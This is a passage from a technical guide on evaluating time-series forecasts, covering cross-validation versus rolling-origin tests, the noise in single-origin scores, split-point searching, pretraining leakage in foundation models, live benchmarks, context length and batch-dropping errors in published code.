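Results on other time-ordered data are similar. Mozetič, Torgo and colleagues (2018), in *How to evaluate sentiment classifiers for Twitter time-ordered data?*, tested a program that labels tweets as negative, neutral or positive. They made 138 pairs of data sets from nearly 1.5 million hand-labelled tweets in 13 languages. In each pair, the first set contained the earliest 10,000, 20,000 or more tweets in one language, and the second contained the next 10,000, on which they measured the program's true performance.

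One study compared three forms of cross-validation with three time-ordered tests. All three forms of cross-validation tended to overestimate the classifier's performance, while the time-ordered tests tended to underestimate it. The best scheme of each type did about equally well, but random folds did significantly worse than blocks.

The classifier used only the words and symbols in a tweet, so lagged values shared between training and test rows cannot explain the weakness of random folds here. Changing topics are a plausible cause, because random folds let the classifier learn the vocabulary of an election or a scandal from other tweets of the same week. Retweets and replies could also put near-copies in both the training and test sets, and Mozetič and colleagues did not try to isolate this effect. The 138 results are not independent, since each larger data set in a language contains the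 smaller ones.

Measurements from many places depend on each other across space as well as time. Oliveira, Torgo and Santos Costa (2018), in *Evaluation Procedures for Forecasting with Spatio-Temporal Data*, used 96 simulated data sets and 17 real ones, which included air pollution, weather and soil conditions at 20 to 900 locations. They held out the last 20% of the time points and forecast with a linear regression and a random forest.

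On the simulated data, which were stationary, every scheme's estimation errors centred near zero. On the real data, random folds underestimated the true error in more than three-quarters of cases. Keeping whole locations together in a fold did not prevent underestimation, but separating the folds in time made it less common. For forecasting, separating folds by time seems more important than separating them by location.

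The ranking of the schemes varied with the type of model. Among nine forms of cross-validation on the real data, random folds had the worst average rank with the random forest, 6.59, and blocks of time had the best, 4.00. With the linear regression, random folds ranked second at 4.35, and blocks of time averaged 5.29. This fits the theory that flexible models are better at exploiting similar rows in the training data, but it is weak evidence on its own. Oliveira and colleagues had only 17 real data sets and found no significant difference between schemes in most of their tests.

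Torgo co-wrote the Twitter and sensor studies and the study of 174 series, and all three use much the same design. Schnaubelt, working separately, also found random folds to be the least reliable scheme on changing data, so that conclusion is more secure than if it rested on any one study.

### A default and an exception

Hewamalage and colleagues recommend rolling-origin evaluation for series that are not short, unless there is a practical obstacle, such as software with another form of cross-validation built in. If a series is so short that the earliest training sets would be too small, they recommend K-fold cross-validation, after dealing with non-stationarity and checking the model's errors for autocorrelation.

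Testing on the next block is a well-supported default. In Schnaubelt's simulations, using it instead of blocked cross-validation increased the typical mistake from 1.8 to 1.9 points when nothing changed, and reduced it from 4.1 to 3.1 when the coefficients fell steadily. Analysts rarely know in advance whether a process will change, so the small loss in the first case is worth accepting for the larger gain in the second. Blocked cross-validation did better on the 97 stationary real series, so an analyst with good reason to believe a series is stationary can reasonably use it instead.

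Support for the exception is mixed. Schnaubelt's results favour cross-validation in short series, even when the process drifts slowly. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič looked for the same effect in 90 series cut to 1,000 values. They repeated their comparison with 100 to 900 values available to the schemes, and the order of the schemes hardly changed.

Neither experiment supports preferring random folds when the series is short. Random folds and blocks performed almost equally well on Schnaubelt's unchanging process, and blocks were usually better on changing data. An analyst who needs the exception could therefore use blocks with almost no loss, and would have some protection if the checks miss a problem.

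### Picking the best of fifty models

The ranking of schemes changes when the goal is to choose a model. In *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Carlos Soares tested ten schemes on 3,111 series. Each scheme used the first 70% of a series to choose one of 50 models, which were versions of 11 learning methods, including random forests, neural networks and linear regressions. The best model was the one with the lowest RMSE on the remaining 30%, and the loss was the percentage by which the chosen model's RMSE exceeded the best model's.

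| Scheme | Picked the best model | Median loss, all series | Under 1,000 values | Over 1,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling origin in expanding blocks | 9% | 0.28% | 1.39% | 0.24% |
| Blocked cross-validation | 10% | 0.29% | 1.34% | 0.25% |
| Blocked, with a gap | 10% | 0.30% | 1.28% | 0.26% |
| Random folds | 9% | 0.32% | 1.30% | 0.29% |
| Repeated holdout | 8% | 0.35% | 1.40% | 0.30% |
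| Last block | 7% | 0.58% | 2.25% | 0.51% |

Even the best schemes usually miss the best model, which a random pick would find 2% of the time. Missing it usually makes little difference to accuracy. If the best model has an RMSE of 100, blocked cross-validation typically chooses one with an RMSE of about 100.3. Many of the candidates were the same method with slightly different settings, and luck in the final 30% helps decide which comes first.

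When used to choose a model, random folds lose only 0.04 percentage points more than the best scheme, even though they are the worst at estimating the error. In short series, they are among the best for choosing a model. Wager's argument from the first section may explain this: if a scheme underestimates every candidate's error by a similar amount, the underestimates cancel when the candidates are compared. Repeated holdout gave the best error estimates on changing series but was slightly below average for choosing a model, perhaps because it trains on only 60% of the data, and the best model for 600 values may not be the best for 1,000.

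Testing on a single block is the only choice that clearly does worse, with a median loss roughly double that of the best schemes for both short and long series. Its losses also vary much more, with an interquartile range of 1.64 percentage points across all series, against 0.68 for blocked cross-validation. Its advantage is speed, because it needs only one fit per model. Random folds took the longest on average.

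The median also doesn't show that every scheme led to some very large losses. Losses were about five times as large in the 371 series with fewer than 1,000 values. These short series make up only 12% of the total, so the overall figures mostly describe long series. In the short series, leaving out the first few origins of the rolling test reduced the loss from 1.44% to 1.30% when the researchers chose models by their average rank across tests, but made no difference when they used the average error.

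An analyst can also use K-fold cross-validation to choose settings inside a rolling-origin test, as *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (2020) does. At certain forecast origins, the researchers used only the data up to that point to choose each model's settings. They picked the settings with the lowest mean squared error in either K-fold cross-validation or a smaller rolling test inside the training data. They then fitted the model to all the data up to the origin and made the forecast to be evaluated. Between these origins, they kept the settings and refitted the model as new data arrived.

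In this arrangement, random folds mix past and future only within the training data, so they can't leak anything from beyond the forecast origin. If they lead to a poor choice of settings, the error reported from the outer test reflects the resulting loss of accuracy.

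## How much does the choice of forecast origin change the reported accuracy?

Moving the forecast origin can greatly change the score, whichever scheme is used. In the thirteen-value series from the first section, the naive forecast's mean absolute error over three steps is 45.7 from origin 9 and 16.0 from origin 10.

### One origin is a small sample

A single origin gives one error at each horizon, and an average of so few errors is imprecise. If an error is normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ², its square has mean σ² and variance 2σ⁴. The mean squared error of n independent forecasts therefore has a standard error of √(2/n), as a share of the true value. The last column shows the range that contains the score nine times out of ten, in multiples of the true value:

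| Independent errors | Standard error | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 0.23 to 2.21 |
| 20 | 32% | 0.54 to 1.57 |
| 50 | 20% | 0.70 to 1.35 |
| 200 | 10% | 0.84 to 1.17 |

With five forecast errors, a model can easily look twice as good or twice as bad as it is. Halving the standard error takes four times as many errors. Real forecast errors also tend to include more extreme values than a normal distribution does, which makes the score less precise. If they follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, every standard error in the table doubles.

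Averaging squared errors over the horizons from one origin reduces the noise only a little. Suppose a monthly series is a random walk and an analyst makes naive forecasts for the next twelve months. The error at each horizon is the sum of all the changes since the origin, so the errors at eleven and twelve months share eleven changes. If the changes are normally distributed, the average of the twelve squared errors is about as noisy as an average of 1.5 independent ones.

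A single origin also tests the model on only one phase of the series. Suppose the noise variance is 1 in calm years and 9 in turbulent ones, and half of all years are turbulent. The long-run mean squared error of a perfect model is 5, but a test on a single year will give a figure near 1 or near 9. Using daily instead of monthly data would make the estimate for that year more precise but would not bring it closer to 5.

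### Why extra origins help less than they seem to

Forecasting from many origins reduces the dependence on any one of them, but forecasts from neighbouring origins overlap. In the ten-year monthly example from the section on rolling origins, a stride of one gave 49 twelve-month forecasts, but only five non-overlapping ones fit in the five-year test period.

For a random walk, forecasts made k months apart share 12 − k of their twelve monthly changes. The correlation between their errors is 1 − k/12, and with normally distributed changes the correlation between their squared errors is (1 − k/12)². Adding up these correlations shows how many independent errors the 49 forecasts are worth:

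| Stride | Forecasts | Equivalent independent errors | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 5 | 5 | 63% |
| 1 month | 49 | 6.5 | 55% |

Treating the 49 errors as independent would understate the standard error, giving 20%. Reaching that precision at this horizon would take about 34 years of test data. At a horizon of one month, the naive forecasts of a random walk have independent errors, so five years of test data provide 60 of them.

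Only a longer test period adds much information about long-range forecasts.

### Is the difference between two forecasts just luck?

Diebold gives an example with two sets of US inflation forecasts, one from a survey of professionals and one from bond prices. Their mean squared errors are 1.80 and 1.92. One of them had to come out ahead in any sample, so the survey's lead may be luck. The Diebold–Mariano test, introduced earlier, checks this by dividing the average loss difference by its standard error. With m forecasts, the squared standard error is approximately

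(1/m) × (γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + …)

where γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γₖ is the covariance between differences k periods apart. The covariance terms allow for overlapping forecasts. If the 49 loss differences had the same autocorrelations as the squared errors above, the correct standard error would be about 2.7 times the one that ignores overlap. A statistic that appeared to be 3, which is strong evidence, would really be 1.1, which is hardly any.

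The loss differences have to be stationary, but the losses themselves don't. If a recession raises both forecasters' losses by the same amount, the increase cancels out of the difference. Diebold suggests plotting the differences over time and testing them for trends and breaks. If one forecaster might be better only in recessions, the analyst can regress the differences on a recession indicator instead of averaging them.

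The allowance for overlap becomes unreliable when the test covers few separate horizons, because the analyst must estimate eleven covariances from perhaps five years of data. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, simulated pairs of equally good models and applied their extension of the test at the 5% level. With series of 100 values, it wrongly indicated a difference in 2.4% of cases at one step ahead and essentially never at four or eight steps. With 500 values, the rate at eight steps was still only 0.5%. A test that rejects equal accuracy this rarely will also miss many real differences. A survey co-written by McCracken reports that a better choice of variance estimator can make tests of multi-step forecasts more accurate.

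The statistic also doesn't follow a normal distribution in some comparisons of nested models, where the larger model is the smaller one plus extra predictors. This happens when the extra predictors are useless, because the two models' forecasts become almost identical as the training data grow and the loss difference shrinks towards zero.

### Trying several split points

None of these corrections help if the analyst chose the test period after seeing the results. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, calculated how much this can distort the results. They compared a benchmark regression with a larger one that adds predictors, refitting both on an expanding training set. Their statistic is the benchmark's total squared error in the test period minus the larger model's, divided by the noise variance.

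Let ρ be the share of the series before the first forecast origin. If the larger model has one useless extra predictor and the noise has constant variance, the statistic in large samples behaves like

√(1 − ρ) × (Z₁² − Z₂²) + ln ρ

where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal variables. The first part averages zero. The second is negative and represents the accuracy lost by estimating a useless coefficient, the same logarithm that appeared in Ing's results. Each split point therefore needs its own threshold for significance. With the right threshold, a test at one split point chosen in advance gives false findings at the intended rate.

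The rate rises when a researcher tries every split from 10% to 90% of the series and reports the most favourable one:

| Intended rate of false findings | One extra predictor | Five extra predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 15% | nearly 22% |
| 10% | 25% | 38% |

The increase is much smaller than it would be with independent tests, because neighbouring split points use almost the same test data. Trying hundreds of them with one extra predictor does about as much harm as running three independent tests. The harm can occur even when every researcher is honest. If many people study the same series and each tries one split, the most striking result may be the one that attracts attention.

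When the extra predictor is useless, the smallest p-value is most likely to come from a split between 80% and 90% of the way through the series. Searching only that range still produces false findings more than 10% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Late splits are also the worst at detecting a useful predictor, because they leave few forecasts to test. Hansen and Timmermann therefore see little reason to start the test late. To correct for a search across splits with one extra predictor, they require the smallest p-value to be below 1.3% instead of 5%.

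They applied this correction to monthly returns on the S&P 500 share index from 1926 to 2010. The benchmark forecast was the average past return, and the larger model added the default spread, the difference in yield between riskier and safer corporate bonds. All the test periods ended in December 2010. When the test period began between the early 1950s and the early 1970s, the p-value was consistently below 5–10%, so a researcher could have reported that the spread predicts returns. When it began earlier or later, the evidence disappeared. The smallest p-value was 3.4%, which the correction raised to more than 10%.

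With the dividend yield as the predictor, the smallest p-value was below 0.001 and remained significant after the correction. In a third example, adding four summary measures of the economy to an autoregression for US inflation seemed to help if the test started in the early 1980s or later, but the smallest p-value, about 0.02, was not significant after the correction.

### The training window and exchange rates

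With a sliding training set, the chosen length also affects the fitted model and the first possible origin. Rossi and Inoue list studies of monthly exchange rates that used 93, 120 and 216 months. In their simulations with 200 observations, trying every length from 30 to 170 raised the rate of false findings from an intended 5% to between 17.5% and 25.3%, depending on the type of test. Trying only five lengths still gave rates of 12.9% to 14.5%.

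A researcher who tries only one training-set length may miss a real effect. In one simulation, an extra predictor was useful for the first 80 periods and useless afterwards. A test detected its usefulness 90% of the time with 40-value training sets but only 23% of the time with 80-value sets. With 80 values, the first forecast origin came just as the predictor stopped working, so the test covered only the period when it was useless.

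Rossi and Inoue's solution is to calculate the statistic for every length from 15% to 85% of the sample, then compare either the largest value or the average with a threshold that accounts for trying many lengths. For a two-sided comparison of non-nested models, the 5% threshold for the largest value is 2.75 instead of the usual 1.96. In the simulation with the vanishing predictor, the test based on the largest value detected the predictor 93.5% of the time.

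They then reconsidered whether economic models can forecast exchange rates better than a random walk, which predicts no change. One model uses differences in interest rates between countries. The other uses inflation and output, following the Taylor rule for how central banks set interest rates. These are the numbers of countries in which each model was significantly better at the 5% level:

| Model | 120-month training set | Largest statistic, corrected | Average statistic, corrected |
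|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Taylor rule | 2 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

For Sweden, the interest-rate model had a statistic of −22.3 with the 120-month training set, far below the 3.7 needed for significance. Its largest statistic was 57.8, well above the corrected threshold of 5.2, so the result changed from failure to clear success.

This success shows that the model beat the random walk with at least one length of training set, usually a short one, but a forecaster at the time would not have known which length to use. The average statistic is closer to what an arbitrary choice of length would have achieved, and it supports far fewer of the models. Rossi and Inoue also warn that searching across countries and models adds to the risk of chance findings, which their test doesn't correct for.

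### Why the M3 and M4 competitions could use one origin

The M3 forecasting competition, published in 2000, had 3,003 series, and the M4 competition of 2018 had 100,000. In both, contestants made one set of forecasts for each series, with the last published value as the origin. A rolling origin would have required the organisers to release the secret test values in stages.

The large number of series makes up for having one origin, as long as the series' scores are not strongly correlated. If the scores have equal variance and a correlation of r with each other, N series are worth N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones:

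| Correlation between scores | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,003 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 750 | 990 |
| 0.01 | 97 | 100 |

If the correlation between series had been even 0.01, the 97,000 additional series in M4 would have added almost no information about accuracy. Series that all ended in the same month could easily be that correlated, because one recession would affect most of the test periods. The series in these competitions ended at different dates, so no single event dominated the results, but different end dates also allow the leak between series that Hewamalage and colleagues described.

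A forecasting competition that uses one origin per series measures average accuracy across many series, but not how much a method's accuracy on a particular series varies over time. One method might have an error of 10 at every origin, while another alternates between 2 and 18. Their averages across thousands of series would be about the same, but a company with one series to forecast could have good reason to prefer the first. A single origin also doesn't test how quickly a fitted model goes out of date.

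The choice of series can affect reported accuracy as much as the choice of dates. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which, for 46% of the tested models, carefully choosing four data sets could have made that model look like the best one.

### Pretrained models and the calendar

Pretrained forecasting models, often called *time series foundation models*, have made the calendar date of a forecast origin matter more in itself. Before them, an analyst could test a model as fairly on data from 1995 as on data from last year, provided the training data stopped at the origin. Developers train a pretrained model once on a large collection of series, and users apply it to new series without refitting it. Examples include Chronos from Amazon, TimesFM from Google and Moirai from Salesforce.

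A model pretrained on data up to 2023 may have learned what happened after a 2019 forecast origin. Rolling the origin through the past doesn't help, because every origin before 2023 has the same problem.

Meyer and colleagues distinguish direct leakage, where the test series was in the pretraining data, from indirect leakage, where the pretraining data included a related series from the same period. They traced the data behind 22 pretrained models and found 401 data sets, of which only 6% had never been used to train or fine-tune any of the models. A data set of Australian electricity demand was pretraining data for two models and supposedly unseen test data for two others.

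Such overlaps are hard to find because the same data appear under different names and at different scales and sampling frequencies. Solar power data for Alabama, for example, appear in one collection as part of a national data set recorded every five minutes, and in another as a separate data set at ten-minute intervals.

Two experiments show that indirect leakage can be large. The first, which Meyer and colleagues cite, forecast passenger numbers on the Madrid metro in 2024 with a model trained on other public transport in the city. The mean absolute error was 439 when the training series ended at the start of the test period and 248, or 43% lower, when they continued through it, even though the model was given no metro data. This is close to a worst case because nearly all the training series tracked metro passenger numbers closely.

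Meyer and colleagues ran the second experiment themselves to test whether the effect persists when few of the training series are related to the test series. They trained a small network on 484 series, including seven national share indices, and forecast the S&P 500 during the market crash of early 2020. In one version, the seven indices ended in December 2019, and in the other they continued through 2020. Up to 1 May, the average error was about 217 in the first version and 190 in the second, so leaking the 2020 data reduced the error by 12%. After that date, the errors were almost equal.

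The evidence from this second experiment is suggestive but weak. The leaky version was better in eight of ten runs, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time if the versions were equally good. All ten runs forecast the same crash in the same index and differed only in their random starting values, so the experiment tests leakage on only one episode.

### How large is the leak in a released model?

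The most careful measurement so far suggests a much smaller effect in one case, daily rainfall in the United States. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, compared rain gauges whose records are in the pretraining data of Chronos with neighbouring gauges from the same national network whose records are not. They used about 300 test windows from each group, all from 2010 to 2014. In the first group, the values in 299 of 300 windows exactly matched the released training files.

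The measure of accuracy was Chronos's training loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the values that occurred. Memorisation should have lowered the loss on the gauges in the training data, but the loss was slightly higher on those gauges than on the others for all four sizes of the model. Five models from other families, whose published lists of training data don't include these gauges, also forecast them less accurately, so the difference probably comes from the rainfall itself.

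After adjusting for difficulty, Yang and colleagues estimate that having seen a gauge's record reduces the loss by less than 4.8–5.2%, if at all, or by less than 5.2–5.7% if they allow for nearby gauges recording the same storms. This limit is more informative than a failure to find an effect, but the study could reliably detect only an advantage of 11.5% or more.

Comparing old data with data recorded after the model's release would have given the wrong answer. One version of Chronos had a lower loss on rainfall from June 2024 onwards than on older records from the same pool of gauges outside the training data. The gap was about twice the difference between the two groups of gauges. The model can't have been trained on the newer data, so that data must have been easier to forecast. Changing the forecast origin can therefore affect the score more than the leak an analyst is trying to measure.

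To find out why the effect was so small, Yang and colleagues continued training six models on data in which they had planted copies of certain windows. Exact copies had a detectable effect after 8 to 80 exposures, depending on the model, except in Moirai, where they had none even after 320. Yang and colleagues estimate that each day of these rainfall records appeared only about once in Chronos's original training. TimesFM also showed clear signs of learning from near-copies after 40 exposures and from mixtures with other series after 20, so indirect leakage is a more serious concern for that model.

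These results are consistent with the larger effects in Madrid. Both groups of gauges recorded much the same weather, and Chronos had been trained on other records of it. Any indirect leak common to both groups therefore cancels out, and the comparison measures only the extra benefit of training on the exact series. Yang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which developers retrained Moirai without a benchmark's training data. The original model had been more accurate on most of the affected data sets, especially at longer horizons. The size of the leak seems to depend on the model, the data and the horizon, so it can't be determined in general from one variable in one country.

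### Window rules in current benchmarks

Most tests of pretrained models use many series with a single split date for each, like the M competitions, but their test data are public. GIFT-Eval, a widely used benchmark, has 23 test data sets from seven fields and a separate collection for pretraining. The separate collection prevents direct leakage only if developers keep the test data out of their own training collections, and it doesn't prevent indirect leakage. Meyer and colleagues think it is better to test each of many series from several origins, and they name TempusBench and fev-bench among the early benchmarks that do this.

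They also propose that every test value be later than the latest training data of any model in the comparison. Developers could then train on any data they liked. Each newer model would require a new test period, so the rule suits benchmarks that collect data continuously.

A test on data from after a model's release may still be retrospective. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), which compares forecasts of the carbon intensity of Nordic electricity, distinguishes such a test from live forecasting. Its main test uses hours after the models' release, but the researchers produced the forecasts when the outcomes were already available. The models can't have learned those outcomes in pretraining, but an analyst who can see them could choose a favourable start date, as Hansen and Timmermann describe. Fixing the analysis plan in advance, as this study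 did, reduces that risk. The study also keeps a log of forecasts issued a few hours after each midnight origin, when most of the 96 target hours are still in the future.

*TS-Arena* (2025) describes a platform that enforces live forecasting for 186 energy series. Each round gives every model the latest 1,000 values. For 15-minute data, that is about ten days, and the horizon is one day. For hourly data, it is about six weeks, and the horizon is three days. Models must submit their forecasts before the next value arrives, so a round with 15-minute data that opens at 14:00 closes at 14:14. The platform also stores each version of the data, so researchers can check what was available at any origin even if the supplier later revises the figures.

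*Impermanent* (2026) applies the same principle to GitHub activity. Models forecast before the outcomes exist, and the benchmark records how their rankings change over time.

### Different origins for different models

In live testing, models join at different times, so their average errors cover different forecast origins and can be misleading to compare. The first results from *TS-Arena* show this in a simulation of 2025 where each model takes part only after its release. Moirai 2 (the small version) has a higher chess-style Elo rating than the older Moirai base model, 1,263 to 1,113, and these ratings compare each pair of models only on rounds in which both took part. Yet Moirai 2 has the worse mean absolute scaled error, at 0.767 over 1,150 rounds compared with 0.753 over 5,090 rounds for the older model. The most likely explanation is that Moirai 2, which was released in November, was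 tested only on rounds late in the year, and that these were harder.

The published intervals understate the uncertainty in the ratings. The platform calculates them by replaying the same rounds in random order 500 times, which measures how much the order matters but not how much a different set of rounds would have changed the result. In addition, a new round of hourly data starts every day and covers three days, so neighbouring rounds share two-thirds of their targets. Even as published, the intervals for the top models overlap.

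*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that live rankings differ greatly from conventional ones. Its benchmark covers subjects from river flow to web traffic and scores models only on values released after the models join. The paper ranks eight pretrained models by a score for probability forecasts. Chronos-2 came first in three conventional benchmarks, but in the June 2026 live test it fell towards the bottom, along with TimesFM-2.5, and Moirai-2.0 came first.

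Wen and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to differences in how well the models cope with change. Their evidence doesn't isolate that cause, because the live benchmark also uses different series. Its main results come from ten data sets and one month. TimesFM-2.5 had the best average rank for point forecasts but ranked below the classical ARIMA model for probability forecasts, so part of the reversal depends on which type of forecast is scored. In weekly rankings from late June to late July, the lead then passed between Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS, two of which had just finished near the bottom on the same score. A month of live data therefore seems too short to produce a stable ranking.

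Running a live test for longer will help most when the forecast horizon is short. *TS-Arena* forecasts one to three days ahead, so it can complete thousands of rounds in a year. A live test of twelve-month forecasts would need five years to cover five non-overlapping periods.

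## How does context length change the reported accuracy?

A longer context gives a model more past values for each forecast. It also leaves fewer windows for training, and sometimes for testing, so the score can change even if the extra values are useless.

### What extra lags add

The second-order autoregression from earlier sections shows the effect of the information alone:

yₜ = 0.5yₜ₋₁ + 0.3yₜ₋₂ + εₜ

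Suppose the series has mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between neighbouring values is 0.5/(1 − 0.3) = 0.714, and between values two steps apart it is 0.5 × 0.714 + 0.3 = 0.657. With no past values, the best forecast is the mean, and the mean squared error is 1. With one lag, the best forecast is 0.714yₜ₋₁ and the error is 1 − 0.714² = 0.490. With two lags, the error falls to 1 − 0.5 × 0.714 − 0.3 × 0.657 = 0.446, which is the noise variance, so more lags can't reduce it further.

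Further lags do add estimation error, about 0.446/n each with n rows. These are large-sample approximations of the one-step error:

| Lags | Known coefficients | Estimated from 100 rows | Estimated from 800 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.495 | 0.490 |
| 2 | 0.446 | 0.455 | 0.447 |
| 11 | 0.446 | 0.495 | 0.452 |
| 24 | 0.446 | 0.553 | 0.459 |

With 100 rows, a model with eleven lags does as badly as a model with one, but with 800 rows, even 24 lags do much better than one. When data is plentiful, a context that is too short is therefore a bigger concern than one that is too long.

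Leaving out a useful lag also makes the errors correlated, which breaks the condition for ordinary cross-validation described earlier.

In seasonal series, accuracy can jump once the context covers a full period. *Simple Feedfoward Neural Networks are Almost All You Need* (2025) gives the example of a series that repeats exactly every 100 steps. A linear model with a context of 100 can copy the value from one period earlier and make no error. A context of 96, a common default in research on neural forecasters, is four steps too short to include that value.

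### Counting the windows

If each window has a context of L values and a horizon of H, a series of n values contains

n − L − H + 1

windows. With 800 training values and a horizon of 96, the counts are:

| Context | Training windows | First value used as a target |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 609 | 97 |
| 192 | 513 | 193 |
| 336 | 369 | 337 |
| 720 | none | – |

A longer context increases the number of weights to estimate and reduces the number of training windows. A linear model that forecasts each step directly has one weight per context value for each step. Increasing the context from 96 to 336 therefore raises the number of weights per step from 96 to 336, while the number of overlapping windows falls from 609 to 369. The model then has nearly enough weights to reproduce the training data. Values 97 to 336 are also never training targets with the longer context, which could help if the process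 has changed since then and hurt if it hasn't.

A longer context leaves fewer training windows, but the loss is small in the long series that most neural-network benchmarks use. A training set of 8,640 hourly values gives 8,449 windows with a context of 96 and 7,825 with a context of 720, which is 7% fewer. Benchmark results that favour long contexts may therefore not apply to a company whose series has 800 values.

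The number of test windows depends on whether contexts may include values from the training period. Suppose the test period has 200 values, and the context and horizon are both 96. If contexts may include training values, there are 200 − 96 + 1 = 105 test windows. If every context must lie inside the test period, there are only 9. Including training values is legitimate because a forecaster at the start of the test period would know them. This differs from the leak described earlier, in which test values end up in a training window.

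A longer context leaves fewer training windows, and the score should reflect that disadvantage. But if it also changes the test windows, the comparison is invalid because the models are forecasting different values. Suppose the noise variance is 4 in the first 96 test values and 1 in the other 104, and contexts may not include values from before the test set. At one step ahead, a perfect model with a context of 1 is scored on values 2 to 200 and has a mean squared error of 2.43. A perfect model with a context of 96 is scored only on values 97 to 200 and has an error of 1, although the two models forecast equally well on the values they share.

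To compare context lengths fairly, the analyst should score every model from the same forecast origins. If some origins have too little history before them to fill the longest context, the analyst should exclude those origins for every model.

A long context can rule out the most interesting forecasts. *Enhancing OHLC Data with Timing Features* (2025) describes a share-price model that needs a fixed number of one-minute records from the same trading day. With a context of M minutes, it can't forecast during the first M minutes after the market opens, when trading is often most volatile. Longer contexts tended to give better models in preliminary tests, but the researchers chose 20 minutes so that the model would work for most of the day.

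### The dropped last batch

Neural-network software usually processes windows in groups called *batches*, and many programs can discard the last batch if it is incomplete. If a program does this with 105 test windows, it scores 96 of them with batches of 32, 64 with batches of 64, and none with batches of 128.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *TFB*, showed that this option can change which model wins. They noted that published code for several forecasting models, including PatchTST and FEDformer, discarded the last batch during testing. Both are *transformers*, neural networks that learn how much weight to give each part of their input when processing the other parts. Qiu and colleagues tested them and a linear model, DLinear, on ETTh2, a set of hourly measurements from electrical transformers. The context was 512 and the horizon 336. The test period of 2,880 values gives 2,545 windows,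 and the number scored depends on the batch size:

| Batch size | Windows scored | PatchTST | FEDformer | DLinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,545 | 0.4203 | 0.4120 | 0.4874 |
| 32 | 2,528 | 0.4138 | 0.4084 | 0.4831 |
| 64 | 2,496 | 0.3999 | 0.4022 | 0.4726 |
| 128 | 2,432 | 0.3750 | 0.3921 | 0.4539 |
| 256 | 2,304 | 0.3561 | 0.3825 | 0.4360 |
| 512 | 2,048 | 0.3483 | 0.3736 | 0.4251 |

FEDformer has the lowest error when the evaluation includes every window, but PatchTST has the lowest at a batch size of 64. At a batch size of 512, PatchTST's error is 17% lower than its error on all windows, and FEDformer's is 9% lower.

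The discarded windows are always the latest ones, and here they were very hard to forecast. If batch size affected nothing else, the figures imply that the last 113 windows had an average error of about 1.40 for PatchTST and 0.84 for FEDformer, compared with 0.375 and 0.392 for the earlier windows. Discarding them is wrong, but they overlap so much that their targets cover less than 19 days, so FEDformer's win on the full test depends on one short period.

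Context length can make this error worse. A longer context takes more memory, so the analyst may have to use smaller batches. The model with the longer context would then be scored on more of the difficult final windows than the other models.

According to *Scaling Law for Time Series Forecasting* (2024), several researchers have reported the problem. Turning the option off for testing fixes it, as that study and Qiu and colleagues did. Scores from older papers may still include the error, so copying them into a new comparison can repeat it.

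### Linear models with long contexts

The choice of context was central to an influential challenge to transformers, *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) compared five transformers with simple linear models on nine data sets. Each linear model's forecast was a weighted sum of the context values, with separate weights for each step ahead. On most of the data sets, the best linear model had a mean squared error 20–50% lower than that of FEDformer, the strongest transformer in the comparison. For household and business electricity use 96 hours ahead, for example, the error was 0.140 for the linear model and 0.193 for FEDformer.

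The linear models used a context of 336 steps and the transformers used 96. Zeng and colleagues chose these lengths to show each type at its best, because linear models tended to underfit with short contexts and transformers tended to overfit with long ones. When they varied the context from 24 to 720 steps for forecasts 720 steps ahead, the linear models improved markedly with longer contexts, while the transformers stayed about the same or got worse.

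Zeng and colleagues also reported a linear model with a context of 96 on two data sets, which makes it possible to see how much the longer context contributed. On one of these, ETTh1, the mean squared errors were:

| Horizon | Linear, context 96 | Linear, context 336 | FEDformer, context 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.400 | 0.375 | 0.376 |
| 192 | 0.438 | 0.418 | 0.420 |
| 336 | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.459 |
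| 720 | 0.515 | 0.624 | 0.506 |

With equal contexts, FEDformer was more accurate at every horizon. With the longer context, the plain linear model matched FEDformer at the two shorter horizons but became much less accurate at 720 steps. On the other data set, daily exchange rates, the linear model was much more accurate than FEDformer even with a context of 96. So context length explains only part of the linear models' success.

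In another experiment, Zeng and colleagues used FEDformer to forecast the same 720 hours of electricity use from either the 96 hours just before them or the 96 hours before those. With the earlier context, the error rose only from 0.251 to 0.265. For forecasts this far ahead, the model seems to have relied mostly on a repeating pattern that appears in both stretches.

### Fixed or tuned contexts

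Many later papers gave every model a context of 96, which favours models that work well with short contexts. Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues (2025), in *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets*, tuned the context length instead. For each model, data set and horizon, they ran 20 trials with contexts of 96, 192, 336, 512 or 720 and chose the settings with the lowest validation error. They averaged the test results over five random starting values.

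The best context depended on how a model handled related series. A context of 96 was best in just 11% of cases for models that forecast each series only from its own past. For models that also used the other series, 96 or 192 was best in 55% of cases, perhaps because the other series supplied information that would otherwise have required a longer history. On weather data, one such model, Crossformer, beat another, TimeMixer, with a context of 96 but lost to it with 336.

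The best context length also depended on sampling frequency. Contexts of around 96 steps (four days) tended to work best for hourly data sets, as contexts of more than 336 steps (three and a half days) did for similar data recorded every 15 minutes. Fixing the context at 96 steps would therefore give the model four days of hourly data but only one day of 15-minute data.

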